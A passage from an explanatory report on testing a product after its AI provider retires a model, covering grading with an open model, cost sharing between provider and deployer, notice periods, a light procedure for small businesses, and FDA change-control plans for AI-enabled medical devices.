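Keeping an open model as the grader may be even more useful, since no company can withdraw it. Kaplan used Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with reviewers on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. An old grader may become worse at judging newer models' answers, so people should still check a sample.

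### Who should pay, and what a small team can skip

Most of the expense of setting a new baseline is the time of the people who write the prompts and read the answers, and computing is a minor part. Suppose the pharmacy is moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6.1 Terra and runs its 2,000 prompts three times on each model, with 500 tokens in and 500 out per run. The answers would cost about $25 in total, before any grading or reasoning.

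The provider chooses the retirement date and gains the freed capacity, and one set of tests on both models would serve thousands of customers. These are good reasons to require it to publish such results, which Anthropic has done for its Haiku models. The deployer earns money from the product and alone knows its instructions and users, so it should pay for tests specific to them. If neither runs these tests, users bear any resulting harm. Abbas and colleagues warn that a company's accounts can make a system look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no claim at all.

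Providers could also give more notice. Kim found that only 14% of developers moved late from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a one-year notice period, and that only 8% of migrations went to another provider, so generous notice would lose a company few customers. But the evidence is mixed. Moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which encourages planning, and 97% of developers moved late from another OpenAI model that had six months' notice. Kim also doesn't account for the capacity needed to keep old models online. Providers could use less capacity by keeping a retired model available for a few more months for testing only, with a low request limit.

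A small business can skip much of the procedure, including the 10,000 prompts, the custom benchmark and the formal statistical test. For broad dangers such as weapons, it can use published results for both models, where they exist. A shop with a chatbot could save 200 real requests with names removed, including the most awkward ones, run them twice on each model with its own system prompt, and read every answer that changed. One person could do that in a day or two. With 200 requests and no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%, which is tolerable for questions about delivery times but not for a service that talks to people in crisis. A tool that only tags photos of furniture needs little more than a check that it still works.

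No deployer should skip saving the old model's answers, since that is the one step it can't do later.

### Medical devices

Replacing a model inside an approved medical product may also require regulatory approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes to a device's AI in a predetermined change control plan, submitted when they first apply for authorisation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

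Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, a monitor that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms while catching at least as many emergencies. This is an acceptance limit like the pharmacy's, but the manufacturer agrees it with a regulator in advance.

The guidance is not binding, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its acceptance criteria, needs a new submission. The planned changes must also be specific, limited and verifiable. A manufacturer writing a plan would probably struggle to describe the replacement of a hosted language model in those terms, because the successor may not exist yet. Eglovitch (2026) reported in May, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, that most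 makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans.

In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's authorisation before the change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that a modified device would undergo its pre-approval tests again, with the original results as the baseline.

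These are proposals and create no duty yet. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October. It is also considering a confidential file in which model developers could give it information about their models, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device's manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

If the FDA required authorisation before each change of model, a 60-day notice period could easily end before the agency decided. A manufacturer would then need a longer guarantee from its provider, or an open model it could keep running for as long as the device is in use.
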